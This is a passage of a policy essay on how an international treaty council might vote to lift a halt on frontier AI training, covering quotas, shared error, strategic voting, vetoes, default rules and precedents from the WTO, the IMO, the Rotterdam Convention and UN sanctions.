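With R = 100, a vote of 11 or 12 would justify lifting the halt and a unanimous vote would not. No treaty could sensibly adopt that rule, because a government that wanted to resume development would sometimes vote no to keep the majority from growing too large. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, had a somewhat similar rule. It tried ordinary capital cases before 23 judges and acquitted a defendant whom all of them found guilty. *When Consensus Acquits* explains this as a protection against a captured court, because honest judges and captured ones are hardest to tell apart when they are unanimous. A unanimous vote might raise the same suspicion in a council whose smaller members depended on one great power.

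Gunn and colleagues made up the 1% and the 90% for their pots, and nobody has measured how often governments share a mistaken view of AI safety. But the table shows a limit on what a quota can achieve. In this example the odds never rise above 216 to 1, so no vote would justify lifting the halt at R = 1,000. Raising the quota would not help, but using separate teams of testers with different methods might.

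The best available measurements of shared error come from AI systems. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Among openly available models from different families, the correlation between errors was about 0.6, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that the models in effect act as a single voter. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, if each voter is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority in an infinitely large group is still wrong about a quarter of the time. Governments' errors might be more or less correlated than those of language models.

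Li and Hai also tested a quota that accounts for costs but ignores correlation. It reduced losses by about 13% compared with majority voting, and accounting for correlation reduced them by about another 3%. This suggests that the simple formula is a reasonable start. However, they tested cost ratios only up to four. At ratios of 100 or 1,000, the result depends on rare cases in which nearly everyone is wrong, and correlation probably matters much more.

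The formula also assumes that governments are as good at recognising danger as they are at recognising safety. Li and Hai's model drops this assumption, and the effect can be large. Suppose the council has 15 optimistic governments, which vote yes 90% of the time when training is safe and 50% of the time when it is dangerous. They are still right 70% of the time on average, but at R = 100 the quota rises from 11 to 14 because a yes vote from them is weaker evidence of safety. If the governments are instead cautious, voting yes 50% of the time when training is safe and 10% of the time when it is dangerous, seven yes votes would be enough. Negotiators would have trouble defending a quota of less than half the council. Still, governments can use each other's past records of caution to help interpret their votes.

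### Repeated votes and a disputed R

If a vote to lift the halt fails, its supporters will probably ask for another. While training remains dangerous, each new vote is another chance to lift the halt wrongly. With a simple majority and a 5% chance of error per vote, the chance of doing so at least once is 40% over ten votes and 64% over twenty. With a quota of 11, it is about 1.3% over twenty votes.

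Repeated votes also make a strict quota less likely to keep the halt in place when training is safe. With a quota of 11, the halt has a 52% chance of being lifted at the first vote and an 89% chance of being lifted within three. These figures assume that governments consider the question afresh at each vote. Most would presumably repeat their last vote unless something had changed, which would weaken both effects of repetition. If a proposal passed by 11 to 4 after nine defeats, those defeats would also be evidence about whether training is safe. To address the problem of repeated votes, a treaty could require new evidence before another vote, or a second successful vote some months after the first.

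The timing of votes also affects R. If the council votes every year, a mistaken no loses one year of AI's benefits. If it votes every ten years, the same mistake does perhaps ten times as much harm, so R is a tenth as large. At 70% reliability, a tenfold change in R moves the quota by about 1.4 votes.

There is no agreed estimate of R. A government that thinks premature resumption could kill everyone might put it in the many thousands, or refuse to put a number on it. One that fears a rival's secret project, or expects AI to cure common diseases, might put it close to one. But governments don't need to agree on an exact value, because each quota is best over a range of values. In the council of 15, at 70% reliability and with even prior odds, the best quota is 11 for any R between 69 and 377, and 12 for any R between 377 and 2,050. Li and Hai likewise suggest looking for a threshold that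 remains best over a plausible range of costs.

R will also change during the halt. Delay may become more harmful if secret projects become more likely, which would lower R. Resuming too early may also become more harmful if chips have piled up and training can restart very quickly, which would raise R. Research should change π as well. If π rises from 10% to 90%, the quota at R = 100 falls from 12 to 9. If negotiators wrote a single quota into the treaty, they would commit later governments to estimates made in the year it was signed.

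### Would governments vote as they judge?

So far each government votes for what its own analysts believe. Under unanimity it may have a reason not to.

If all 15 members of a council must agree to lift the halt, a government may vote yes even though its own analysts think training is still dangerous. Its vote affects the outcome only if the other 14 all vote yes, since a single no vote keeps the halt in place. The government might reason that, in that case, 14 other assessments outweigh its own, so it should vote yes too. But if every doubtful government reasons this way, some of the 14 yes votes will come from governments whose analysts also saw danger.

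Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked this out for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) summarizes this line of work as showing that strategic jurors convict more innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones under unanimity than under many other rules, including simple majority.

The result also holds for the council of 15 if the two errors are equally harmful. If each member is right 70% of the time, a council that votes strategically under unanimity lifts the halt 21% of the time when training is dangerous and fails to lift it 48% of the time when training is safe. Under a simple majority, each error occurs 5% of the time.

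When R = 100, however, each government that saw signs of danger would vote yes under unanimity with a probability of about 35%. The council would lift the halt prematurely about one time in 9,000, compared with one in 1,500 under a quota of 11, but when training was safe it would lift the halt only 4% of the time. For a decision with such unequal stakes, strategic voting under unanimity seems to cause mainly needless delay. A quota of 11 gives no government a reason to vote against its own evidence. A government's vote decides the matter only when the others split ten to four in favor of lifting, and its own assessment should then settle it.

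Experiments support part of the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a decision like a jury's. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but not group decisions.

The best-known reply, Coughlan (2000), changes the model to allow either a mistrial or some communication before the vote, as real trials do. With either change, Coughlan found general conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly, and when they do, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. The possibility of a mistrial matters because a vote to acquit can then also be decisive, when all the other jurors vote to acquit. A failed vote to lift a halt loosely resembles a mistrial because the question can come back, but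 keeping the halt, unlike acquitting in that version of the model, requires no agreement.

Communication is more relevant, because governments would talk for months before a vote, though it's less clear that they would be frank. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) found that unanimity supports full sharing of information only if everyone knows that all the members want the same thing. Feddersen told Chen, for *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) offers a way for members with different preferences to pool what they know, but it depends on a different model of the information they hold. Odora writes in *Deliberation and Voting* that honest talk breaks down under every voting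 rule in large electorates whose members' interests partly conflict.

The United States and China want different things from AI, and each would know it. So Coughlan's defence of unanimity probably applies only partly to a halt. It would apply better if governments could show each other test results that anyone could check. A consensus rule would then give those who wanted to resume a strong reason to publish everything, because they would have to convince the most sceptical member.

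### When votes express interests

Governments may also disagree because they want different things, and more evidence will not settle that. A country with a leading AI company could gain a great deal if development resumed, while a country without one would share the danger and might see little of the profit.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh two costs that a member faces under any quota, meaning the share of votes needed to pass a decision. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions impose on the member. They fall as the quota rises, because fewer decisions can pass over the member's objection, and they reach zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of getting enough members to agree. They rise with the quota, steeply near unanimity, because each remaining member can hold out for a better deal. The best quota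 minimises the sum of the two costs. On this account, a simple majority has no special status, and the more a decision could harm those who oppose it, the larger the majority it should need.

The last few votes are the hardest to win. With a quota of 11 out of 15, 1,365 different groups of 11 could pass a proposal, so a member that asks for too much can be left out. With a quota of 14, there are only 15 possible groups of 14, and with unanimity there is only one group. If each government has a 90% chance of being willing to lift the halt, independently of the others, there is a 99% chance that at least 11 are willing but only a 21% chance that all 15 are.

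Lifting a halt would expose every member to a possible catastrophe, including those that voted against it, which favours requiring a large majority. But a halt also burdens members for as long as it lasts. Unanimity lets any government block lifting, so a single government could keep all the others under the halt against their will. Those governments did agree to the halt when they joined, but their agreement may carry less weight after 20 years and several changes of leadership.

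Interests also change the earlier calculation, because a government's vote gives no information about safety if it would be the same whatever the evidence. Suppose four of the 15 governments would always vote yes because they expect to win the race that follows. Only the other 11 votes carry information, and at 70% reliability and R = 100, nine of those 11 would have to be in favour. The quota should then be 13 instead of 11. If the four would always vote no, it should be nine, and if two would always vote yes and two would always vote no, it should be 11 again. Negotiators would therefore have to know who would sit on the council before they could choose its quota well.

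### When any one state can act

The lowest possible quota is one, which lets any state resume development whenever it thinks best. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this goes wrong even if every state means well. If N states can each act alone and each independently misjudges a dangerous step as safe with probability p, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For ten states that each err 5% of the time, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The most optimistic state decides for everyone, and the more states there are, the further its estimate is likely to be from the truth.

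Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They compare it to an auction in which the winner is the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth. An experienced bidder allows for this by bidding less, and a state could make a similar allowance by asking what it would mean to be the only one of ten that thought resumption safe. In their model, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate of the benefit, but each of four agents should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. This resembles the doubtful government's reasoning under unanimity, except that here it makes an optimist hold back.

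They doubt that many people would manage this calculation, so they also suggest that those able to act take a majority vote and accept the result. With ten states, a 5% error rate and independent errors, the chance that six or more are wrong together is about three in a million. They point out, however, that this electorate would exclude states that could have built the technology but chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea.

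One objection is that much progress began with people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle does not clearly pass a test against the historical record. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that a bias towards acting alone did some good. The objection is also weaker for a halt, because the world survived the mistakes of earlier mavericks and could learn from them, while people might not survive a wrong decision to resume training.

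The curse also works in reverse when every state has to agree. If ten states must all consent to lift the halt, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that training is still dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks a safe resumption. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as symmetric. The probabilities are the same, but the harm from a mistake differs by a factor of R.

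## What happens when a single state can block the decision?

A government trying to judge whether it is safe to resume AI development may misread the evidence and block a safe resumption. Governments also use vetoes for reasons other than safety, and sometimes for several at once.

### Three motives for blocking

A government may block a decision to end the halt because it believes that training is still dangerous or that the proposed terms would leave it vulnerable to a rival. It may instead be using linkage, which means withholding consent on one matter to gain a concession on another. Or it may want money, chips or access to later models in exchange for its vote.

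New evidence or a better text can resolve a sincere objection, but it won't change the vote of a government that is holding out for something else, such as money. Other governments may struggle to tell the two apart, because a government that wants money has an incentive to say it is worried about safety. This matters more for a halt than for a trade deal, because if the objector is right about the danger, paying it to vote yes could end the halt too early.

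### What a veto is worth

Suppose ten states need consensus to lift a halt. Nine would gain $10 billion each from resuming now, and the tenth would neither gain nor lose. If the tenth can delay the decision for a year, and the delay would cost the other nine $9 billion in total, they should be willing to pay up to $9 billion for its consent. If it can block the decision permanently, the others stand to lose the whole $90 billion, and it can demand almost that much. How much it gets depends partly on how much each side loses by waiting, and the tenth state loses nothing.

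Now suppose three states are indifferent and the other seven still stand to gain $90 billion in total from ending the halt. Each of the three demands $40 billion for its consent. The seven could gain by meeting any one of these demands, but together the demands come to $120 billion, so the halt continues. If each had asked for $25 billion, all ten states would have gained.

Blockers might foresee this and ask for less, but probably still too much. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot solved a similar problem in 1838, in which one monopolist sells the copper and another the zinc used to make brass. Suppose the blockers know only that the non-blocking states' gain from a deal is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 billion, and each blocker names its price without consulting the rest. If one blocker asks for d billion dollars and the other blockers together ask for D billion,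 the deal succeeds with probability 1 − (d + D)/100. The blocker's expected payment is highest when d = (100 − D)/2, so n identical blockers each ask for 100/(n + 1) billion dollars.

| States selling a veto | Each demands | Total demanded | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 billion | $50 billion | 50% |
| 2 | $33 billion | $67 billion | 33% |
| 4 | $20 billion | $80 billion | 20% |
| 9 | $10 billion | $90 billion | 10% |

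As the number of blockers grows, each one demands less, but their combined demands rise and the deal usually fails. The blockers also do worse, since nine can expect a combined $9 billion, compared with $25 billion for a single blocker. The model is too pessimistic because real governments can talk to each other and revise their demands, but it still gives a reason to keep the number of vetoes small.

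### Blocks that lasted months, and blocks that lasted decades

Pakistan has blocked talks on a fissile-material treaty since 2009 over what looks like a real objection. The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, decides by consensus. In 1995 it agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In May 2009 it adopted a programme of work that included the talks, with Pakistan's agreement. But the Conference needs a new programme every year, and Pakistan has since refused any that would start negotiations. It argues that a ban covering only future production would lock in India's advantage in existing stocks, especially after the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rules in 2008. Negotiations had not begun by 2025. Nobody can be sure how many other members would object if Pakistan stopped blocking the talks.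 The case suggests that a procedure for lifting an AI halt should not require consensus at several stages, because a government that agreed at one stage could block the next.

Commercial interests seem to explain much of the blocking under the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals. Listing a chemical does not ban it, but requires exporters to respect an importing country's informed decision on whether to accept it. Listing requires consensus, and the parties first considered chrysotile (white asbestos) in 2006. Canada, then a producer, was among the objectors in 2011. Quebec's industry argued that chrysotile is safe if handled according to proper guidelines (Nebehay, 2011). Canada later supported the listing, but other countries continued to block it. The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* names seven states accused of doing so: Russia, Kazakhstan,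 Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Zimbabwe, India and Vietnam. At the parties' eighth meeting, in 2017, a handful of countries again prevented the listing, against the recommendation of the convention's scientific committee, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*. In 2025 the parties listed two chemicals but failed to agree on eight others, including chrysotile, according to an EU document on the Austrian Parliament's website.

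The United States alone is responsible for the longest-running block at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It has prevented appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, since 2017, according to RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. The United States complains that the judges created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and cites 56 examples between 2000 and 2019.

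That objection may be sincere, but blocking appointments also benefits the United States. A country that loses a case can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court that has no judges. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) cites a WTO official's count of 25 such appeals. The United States filed one in February 2026, over tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, at the same meeting where it blocked appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

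India used linkage at the WTO in 2014. Ministers had agreed in Bali the previous December on a treaty to simplify customs procedures, and members were due to adopt the protocol for it by 31 July. India withheld consent mainly because it wanted lasting protection for its public food stocks. It buys grain for these stocks at set prices, which risked breaching WTO subsidy limits. The Bali ministers had promised not to bring cases against such schemes for the time being, but India feared that the promise would run out in 2017. India and the United States settled in November 2014, and members adopted the protocol on 27 November, about four months late, together with a clarification that the promise would last until they found a permanent solution. They had not agreed on one by 2025.

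India's demand was easy for the other states to meet. The blocks by Pakistan and the United States may have lasted much longer because Pakistan wants a different treaty and the United States wants a different court.

Few governments admit to selling a vote, so it is hard to document cases where a state threatens a veto to get money. In one suspected case, Hungary was threatening in December 2023 to block the opening of European Union membership talks with Ukraine. On 13 December the European Commission released about €10 billion of frozen funds to Hungary, and the next day Prime Minister Viktor Orbán left the room while the other leaders approved the talks. The Commission said it had released the money because Hungary had reformed its courts. The European Parliament later sued the Commission over the release.

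A state can also block a decision by doing nothing. Under Article XIV of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. As of 2025, nine of those ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed; and Russia had revoked its ratification in November 2023. India had objected to the list from the start and blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament. Supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty still needed all 44 ratifications to enter into force. President Clinton signed the treaty, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999. If lifting a halt required ratification by named states, their legislatures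 would also hold vetoes.

Most of these states were resisting a new restriction or a court's power over them. A government that blocked the lifting of a halt would keep an existing restriction in place, as a permanent member of the Security Council can by vetoing an end to sanctions. The other states could withdraw, so a long block might be harder to sustain than Pakistan's has been.

The other states could not easily work around the blocker either. When consensus fails at the WTO, willing members often go ahead on their own. According to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, 61 members have joined a substitute system of appeals. After a worldwide agreement not to tax electronic transmissions lapsed in March 2026, 60 of the 166 members agreed to ban such taxes permanently among themselves, Mail & Guardian reports. Neither arrangement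 endangers the members that stayed out. But if a group of states resumed AI development while one state refused to lift the halt, they would be training the systems that state feared.

### Majority voting moves the pressure elsewhere

Under majority voting, no state can block a decision alone, but a powerful state can still recruit others to help block it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, votes when its members can't reach consensus. In April 2025 its environment committee voted 63 to 16 to approve a "net-zero framework" that would charge ships for emissions above set limits. Adoption in October required support from two-thirds of the parties voting.

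The United States campaigned openly against the framework. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues rejected it as a global carbon tax in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. In October, American officials threatened individual delegations, according to nine diplomats who spoke to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. The officials reportedly told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors could no longer go ashore at American ports, and warned Caribbean diplomats that they might be barred from the United States. The administration denied making personal threats or intimidating anyone, but acknowledged derailing the deal. It had also publicly listed visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions as possible consequences for supporters. E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats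 in bid to kill shipping rules* cites eight European sources who confirmed that delegates had reported threats. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, though the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said on the record that he had never experienced such a meeting in 28 years (AFP's *UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize* (2025)).

On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025), so the committee never voted on the framework itself. Some of the 57 had supported the framework in April. If four of them had voted against adjourning, the vote would have been tied and the motion would have failed.

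Even if supporters had won the adoption vote, IMO members could have overturned it if states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage objected in writing. Supporters feared they would not win decisively enough (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year*). Under the usual procedure, objections from a third of the parties would also be enough (the Liberian ship registry LISCR's *MEPC ES 2 meeting summary*).

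The one-year postponement has now lasted more than a year. MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the committee set up a working group in May 2026 to bring members' positions closer together. The group finished in November without an agreed text, and several delegations had begun to argue that mandatory payments fell outside the relevant part of the shipping convention. The IMO then reassigned the day reserved for the adoption vote to further negotiation, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

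On 4 December members put off adoption again, although most still backed the core design (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). They will continue from a weaker text. One of its options, proposed by a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into a fund (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). The replacement would need approval in April 2027 and adoption in October (Arab News, *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*). Any carbon price will now start in 2029 at the earliest (The Straits Times, *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*). Opponents have therefore gained much of what they wanted from a motion that formally decided only a date.

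In a council deciding on a halt, a great power could use this kind of pressure either to prolong the halt or to end it. If lifting the halt required 11 of 15 votes, a power that wanted to keep it would need four other governments to join it, and one that wanted to end it would need ten. A high quota therefore makes it harder to end a halt through threats and easier to prolong one. Strict limits on adjournment would also help. At the IMO, opponents needed only a simple majority to postpone a measure that required two-thirds to pass.

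Secret ballots might protect small states from retaliation, since nobody can reliably punish a vote they cannot see. But they also hide the vote from a government's own citizens, who may want to know whether it voted to restart AI development that could kill them.

### Four remedies for a veto

Several environmental treaties allow a vote when consensus fails. The possibility of a vote can push countries to find common ground even if nobody calls one, according to Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*. But states that benefit from consensus can also block the voting rule. Oil-producing countries did this at the UN climate talks in 1991, according to the same article, and the rule remains unsettled 35 years later. The chair's August 2025 draft of a plastics treaty would have let the parties decide by a three-quarters majority, but negotiators did not agree on the draft (Down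 To Earth's *Consensus fails to unlock global plastic treaty negotiations in Geneva* (2025)).

The Rotterdam parties came close to adding a voting rule. Australia and Switzerland led a proposal for a new annex that would let three-quarters of the parties voting add chemicals to it. The amendment itself also needed three-quarters. It received 92 of 132 votes (70%) in a secret ballot, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *UN Convention Defiled*, which left it seven votes short. OHS Reps' *Narrow defeat in bid for global right to know* reports only 32 votes against, which does not match a total of 132. On either count, a minority kept its power to block. Negotiators of a halt would do better to settle the voting rule before the treaty takes effect, while governments do not yet know which of them will want to block.

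Under consensus minus one, a decision can pass despite a single state's objection. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted a version in January 1992 for clear and gross violations of its commitments, and used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia. Two allies can still block a decision by objecting together. The rule would not have settled the chrysotile dispute, in which several states objected at once. It would have allowed fissile-material talks to start without Pakistan's consent, but Pakistan could still have refused to sign the resulting treaty. On the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, the rule would let the United States or China lift the halt alone.

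A treaty could also require a state to give written reasons for its veto, though the WTO record gives little reason to expect this to help. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the American trade office (USTR) set out its objections to the Appellate Body and questioned the value of repeating the proposal at all. Such statements have not moved either side. A stricter rule might work better for a halt. The objecting government would have to name the test result or safeguard that would change its vote, and outside experts would report whether developers had supplied it. The government could still invent a pretext, but changing it every year would be harder.

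A time limit can help the blocking state or its opponents, depending on what happens when it expires. HEJSupport's *Outcomes of the Triple Conference of the Parties to the Chemical Conventions* describes Kazakhstan's proposal that the Rotterdam parties drop any agenda item left unresolved after three regular meetings. Chrysotile's defenders would then have needed to hold out for only three meetings. The WTO's limit works against the blocking state. In November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel of judges on American tariffs. Under WTO rules this only delays the panel, because members must set it up at the next meeting where the request appears unless all of them, including Brazil, agree not to.

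A halt treaty could copy this by letting one government postpone lifting for a year. In the bargaining example, a blocker could then extract at most $9 billion, down from $90 billion. But a government with a well-founded fear would also get only a year. The treaty might let it renew the delay if it produced new evidence or won the support of a few other governments.

### What might a state demand?

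No government has yet had the chance to trade its vote on an AI halt, so the demands described here are inferred from current disputes. The most likely demand is for access to chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and if those controls were still in force at the time of a vote, China could refuse to lift the halt until the United States relaxed them. China might be using its vote to win a concession in a separate dispute, or it might really object to resuming, since doing so with far fewer chips than the United States could leave it behind. The United Arab Emirates made a comparable demand in 2021, when it held up an increase in oil output by the OPEC+ group to win a higher production baseline for itself.

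Russia or Iran might ask for relief from sanctions if either had a veto. Sanctions have little to do with whether training is safe, so other members would probably recognise the demand as linkage, but they might agree to it if the delay was hurting them enough. China could also ask the United States to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. China might make a demand that large to keep the halt in place without saying so. The United States would have its own demands, for example on Chinese exports of rare earths. Under the MIRI agreement both governments could bargain this way, and their existing disagreements would give each of them many possible demands.

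A treaty could allow objections only if they rest on evidence about safety or breaches of the agreement. Governments would still bargain in private, but the rule would make it harder for a state to defend an open demand about an unrelated issue such as Taiwan.

### Why states might still want a veto

A veto protects a state from being outvoted on questions of its own survival. Pakistan's position frustrates most members of the Conference on Disarmament, but its government believes the proposed treaty would leave the country permanently weaker than India, which it has fought several times. Few governments would accept a majority vote on such a question, and those that expected to lose would probably not join the body that held the vote. The great powers made their veto a condition of creating the United Nations in 1945 for much the same reason.

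The argument for a veto is stronger for lifting a halt than for most decisions. A state that wants to resume training and loses the vote can withdraw and start, despite the political consequences, but withdrawing does not protect a state that thinks training is dangerous from other states' training. A veto may be the only legal protection such a state can have, and its government might refuse to give up its own AI programme without one.

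But this supports a veto only if the holder uses it to prevent premature resumption, and the WTO's members did not design their consensus rule to let one member close the court. The case for a veto also weakens as membership grows. Giving the United States and China a veto each may be necessary to get them to join at all. But if 150 governments hold vetoes, and each independently has a 1% chance of blocking for some unrelated reason, the chance of at least one such block is 78%.

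## What stays in force when the vote is deadlocked?

A veto blocks a decision, so its effect depends on what happens when no decision is made. A government can use a veto to prolong a halt that continues until its members lift it, or to end one that lapses unless its members renew it.

### How the default changes the two errors

Suppose again that the council has 15 governments and each judges correctly 70% of the time. If the halt continues by default and 11 governments must vote to lift it, the council wrongly lifts it about once in 1,500 votes when training is dangerous, and fails to lift it 48% of the time when training is safe. If the halt lapses by default and 11 must vote to renew it, it lapses 48% of the time when training is dangerous, and is needlessly renewed about once in 1,500 votes when training is safe. If training is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and premature resumption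 is a hundred times as harmful as needless delay, the expected loss is about 88 times as large when the halt lapses by default as when it continues. Requiring unanimity to renew the halt would be worse still, because all 15 governments would recognise the danger and renew it in only about one vote in 210.

Negotiators could correct for this by lowering the quota for renewal. A halt that continues unless 11 of 15 governments vote to lift it gives the same result as one that lapses unless five vote to renew it, since both end only if at least 11 governments want them to. But few governments would sign an agreement that let five states renew a restriction on all 15. The two rules are equivalent only if every government votes, because one that abstains or is absent helps whichever outcome is the default.

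### The reverse veto

The UN Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes to adopt a measure, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. David Caron, an American professor of international law, pointed out in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993) that the same rule applies to ending a measure. Once the Council has imposed sanctions with no end date, one permanent member can keep them in force even if the other 14 members want to end them. Caron called this the reverse veto. He suggested that the Council could include an easier voting rule for ending a measure in the original resolution.

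The sanctions on Iraq became the standard example. The Council imposed a trade embargo in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Resolution 687 of April 1991 made the end of the ban on Iraqi exports depend mainly on the Council agreeing that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. This did little to limit the veto, because the United States or Britain could refuse to agree that Iraq had done so. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American Secretary of State, even rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. France, Russia and China increasingly favoured relief but could not get it without American and British consent.

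Iraq had met much of the condition years earlier. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that the country had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. But Iraq had also obstructed inspectors and hidden records, so a government in the 1990s could reasonably have doubted this. The long delay also caused problems. A country that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has little reason to cooperate, and by 2000 Iraq was evading the embargo by selling oil to its neighbours outside the UN's control.

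The embargo ended in May 2003, after the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq and overthrown its government. The United States by then wanted the sanctions lifted so that Iraq could export freely. France and Russia had argued for relief for years, but they could now hold it up, and they bargained for a larger UN role in Iraq before voting in favour. Governments negotiating a halt shouldn't assume that the states that are cautious today will be the ones using a reverse veto in 20 years.

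The Council began putting end dates on some sanctions in 2000, partly because of Iraq. Its 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea lapsed on schedule in 2001, after the two countries made peace. An end date removes the reverse veto, but it lets a permanent member end sanctions by vetoing their renewal. Russia did this to the sanctions on Mali in August 2023, although 13 of the 15 members voted to renew them. Renewal can also fail without a veto, because it needs nine votes. The arms embargo on South Sudan was renewed in both 2024 and 2025 with exactly nine votes in favour and six abstentions.

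The UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel stopped work at the end of April while the sanctions stayed in force. An AI halt could fail in the same way if the training threshold were permanent but the inspectors' mandate or budget needed regular renewal.

### Renewal, objection and rejection

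Three agreements from trade and fishing show how an agreement's wording affects what stays in force during a deadlock. The first is the World Trade Organization's moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streamed films. Members adopted it temporarily in 1998 and kept renewing it. Their 2024 decision extended it until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and stated that it would then expire. Keeping it therefore required the consent of all 166 members.

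Before the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, members submitted four formal proposals, all of which would have extended the moratorium. Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026) reports that the United States and a group including Switzerland wanted to make it permanent, while Brazil and the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group wanted to extend it to the next conference. India had long opposed the moratorium because of the lost revenue. According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members agreed to an extension until the end of 2030, and Brazil and Turkey blocked it. The United States was a party to the dispute, but Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) also attributes the stalemate to the length of the extension. With no agreement on the length, the moratorium expired at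 the end of March. Brazil may have preferred no moratorium to a long one, or each side may have expected the other to give way.

The deadlock also prevented formal adoption of a plan for WTO reform, which members had made conditional on a deal about digital duties, as IISD, a think tank on trade and development, reports. A second moratorium, which protected members from certain complaints under the WTO's intellectual-property agreement, also expired, although India supported extending it (Financial Express' *E commerce moratorium to come up at WTO's Geneva meeting*). Officials took the unfinished texts back to Geneva, where the WTO's General Council met on 5 and 6 October without reaching a decision, McLoone reported in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026). The moratorium on digital duties was still not in force at that point.

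The smaller group that agreed to ban the duties among themselves had 67 participants by October, but other members were blocking WTO recognition of their agreement. The United States even objected to the Director-General acting as the agreement's depositary (the official who keeps a treaty's formal documents), according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

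The lapse probably did little immediate harm. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) says countries are unlikely to start taxing downloads at once, because doing so is difficult in practice. A lapsed AI halt might leave less time before harm occurs.

The second agreement bars unregulated commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Nine states and the European Union signed it in 2018, before anyone had begun commercial fishing there, and it took effect in June 2021. Under Article 13, it lasts for 16 years and then renews for five years at a time. Any party can end it for everyone by formally objecting to an extension, either at the last meeting before expiry or in writing at least six months beforehand. The Arctic agreement therefore continues if governments do nothing, whereas the WTO moratorium needed a new decision each time.

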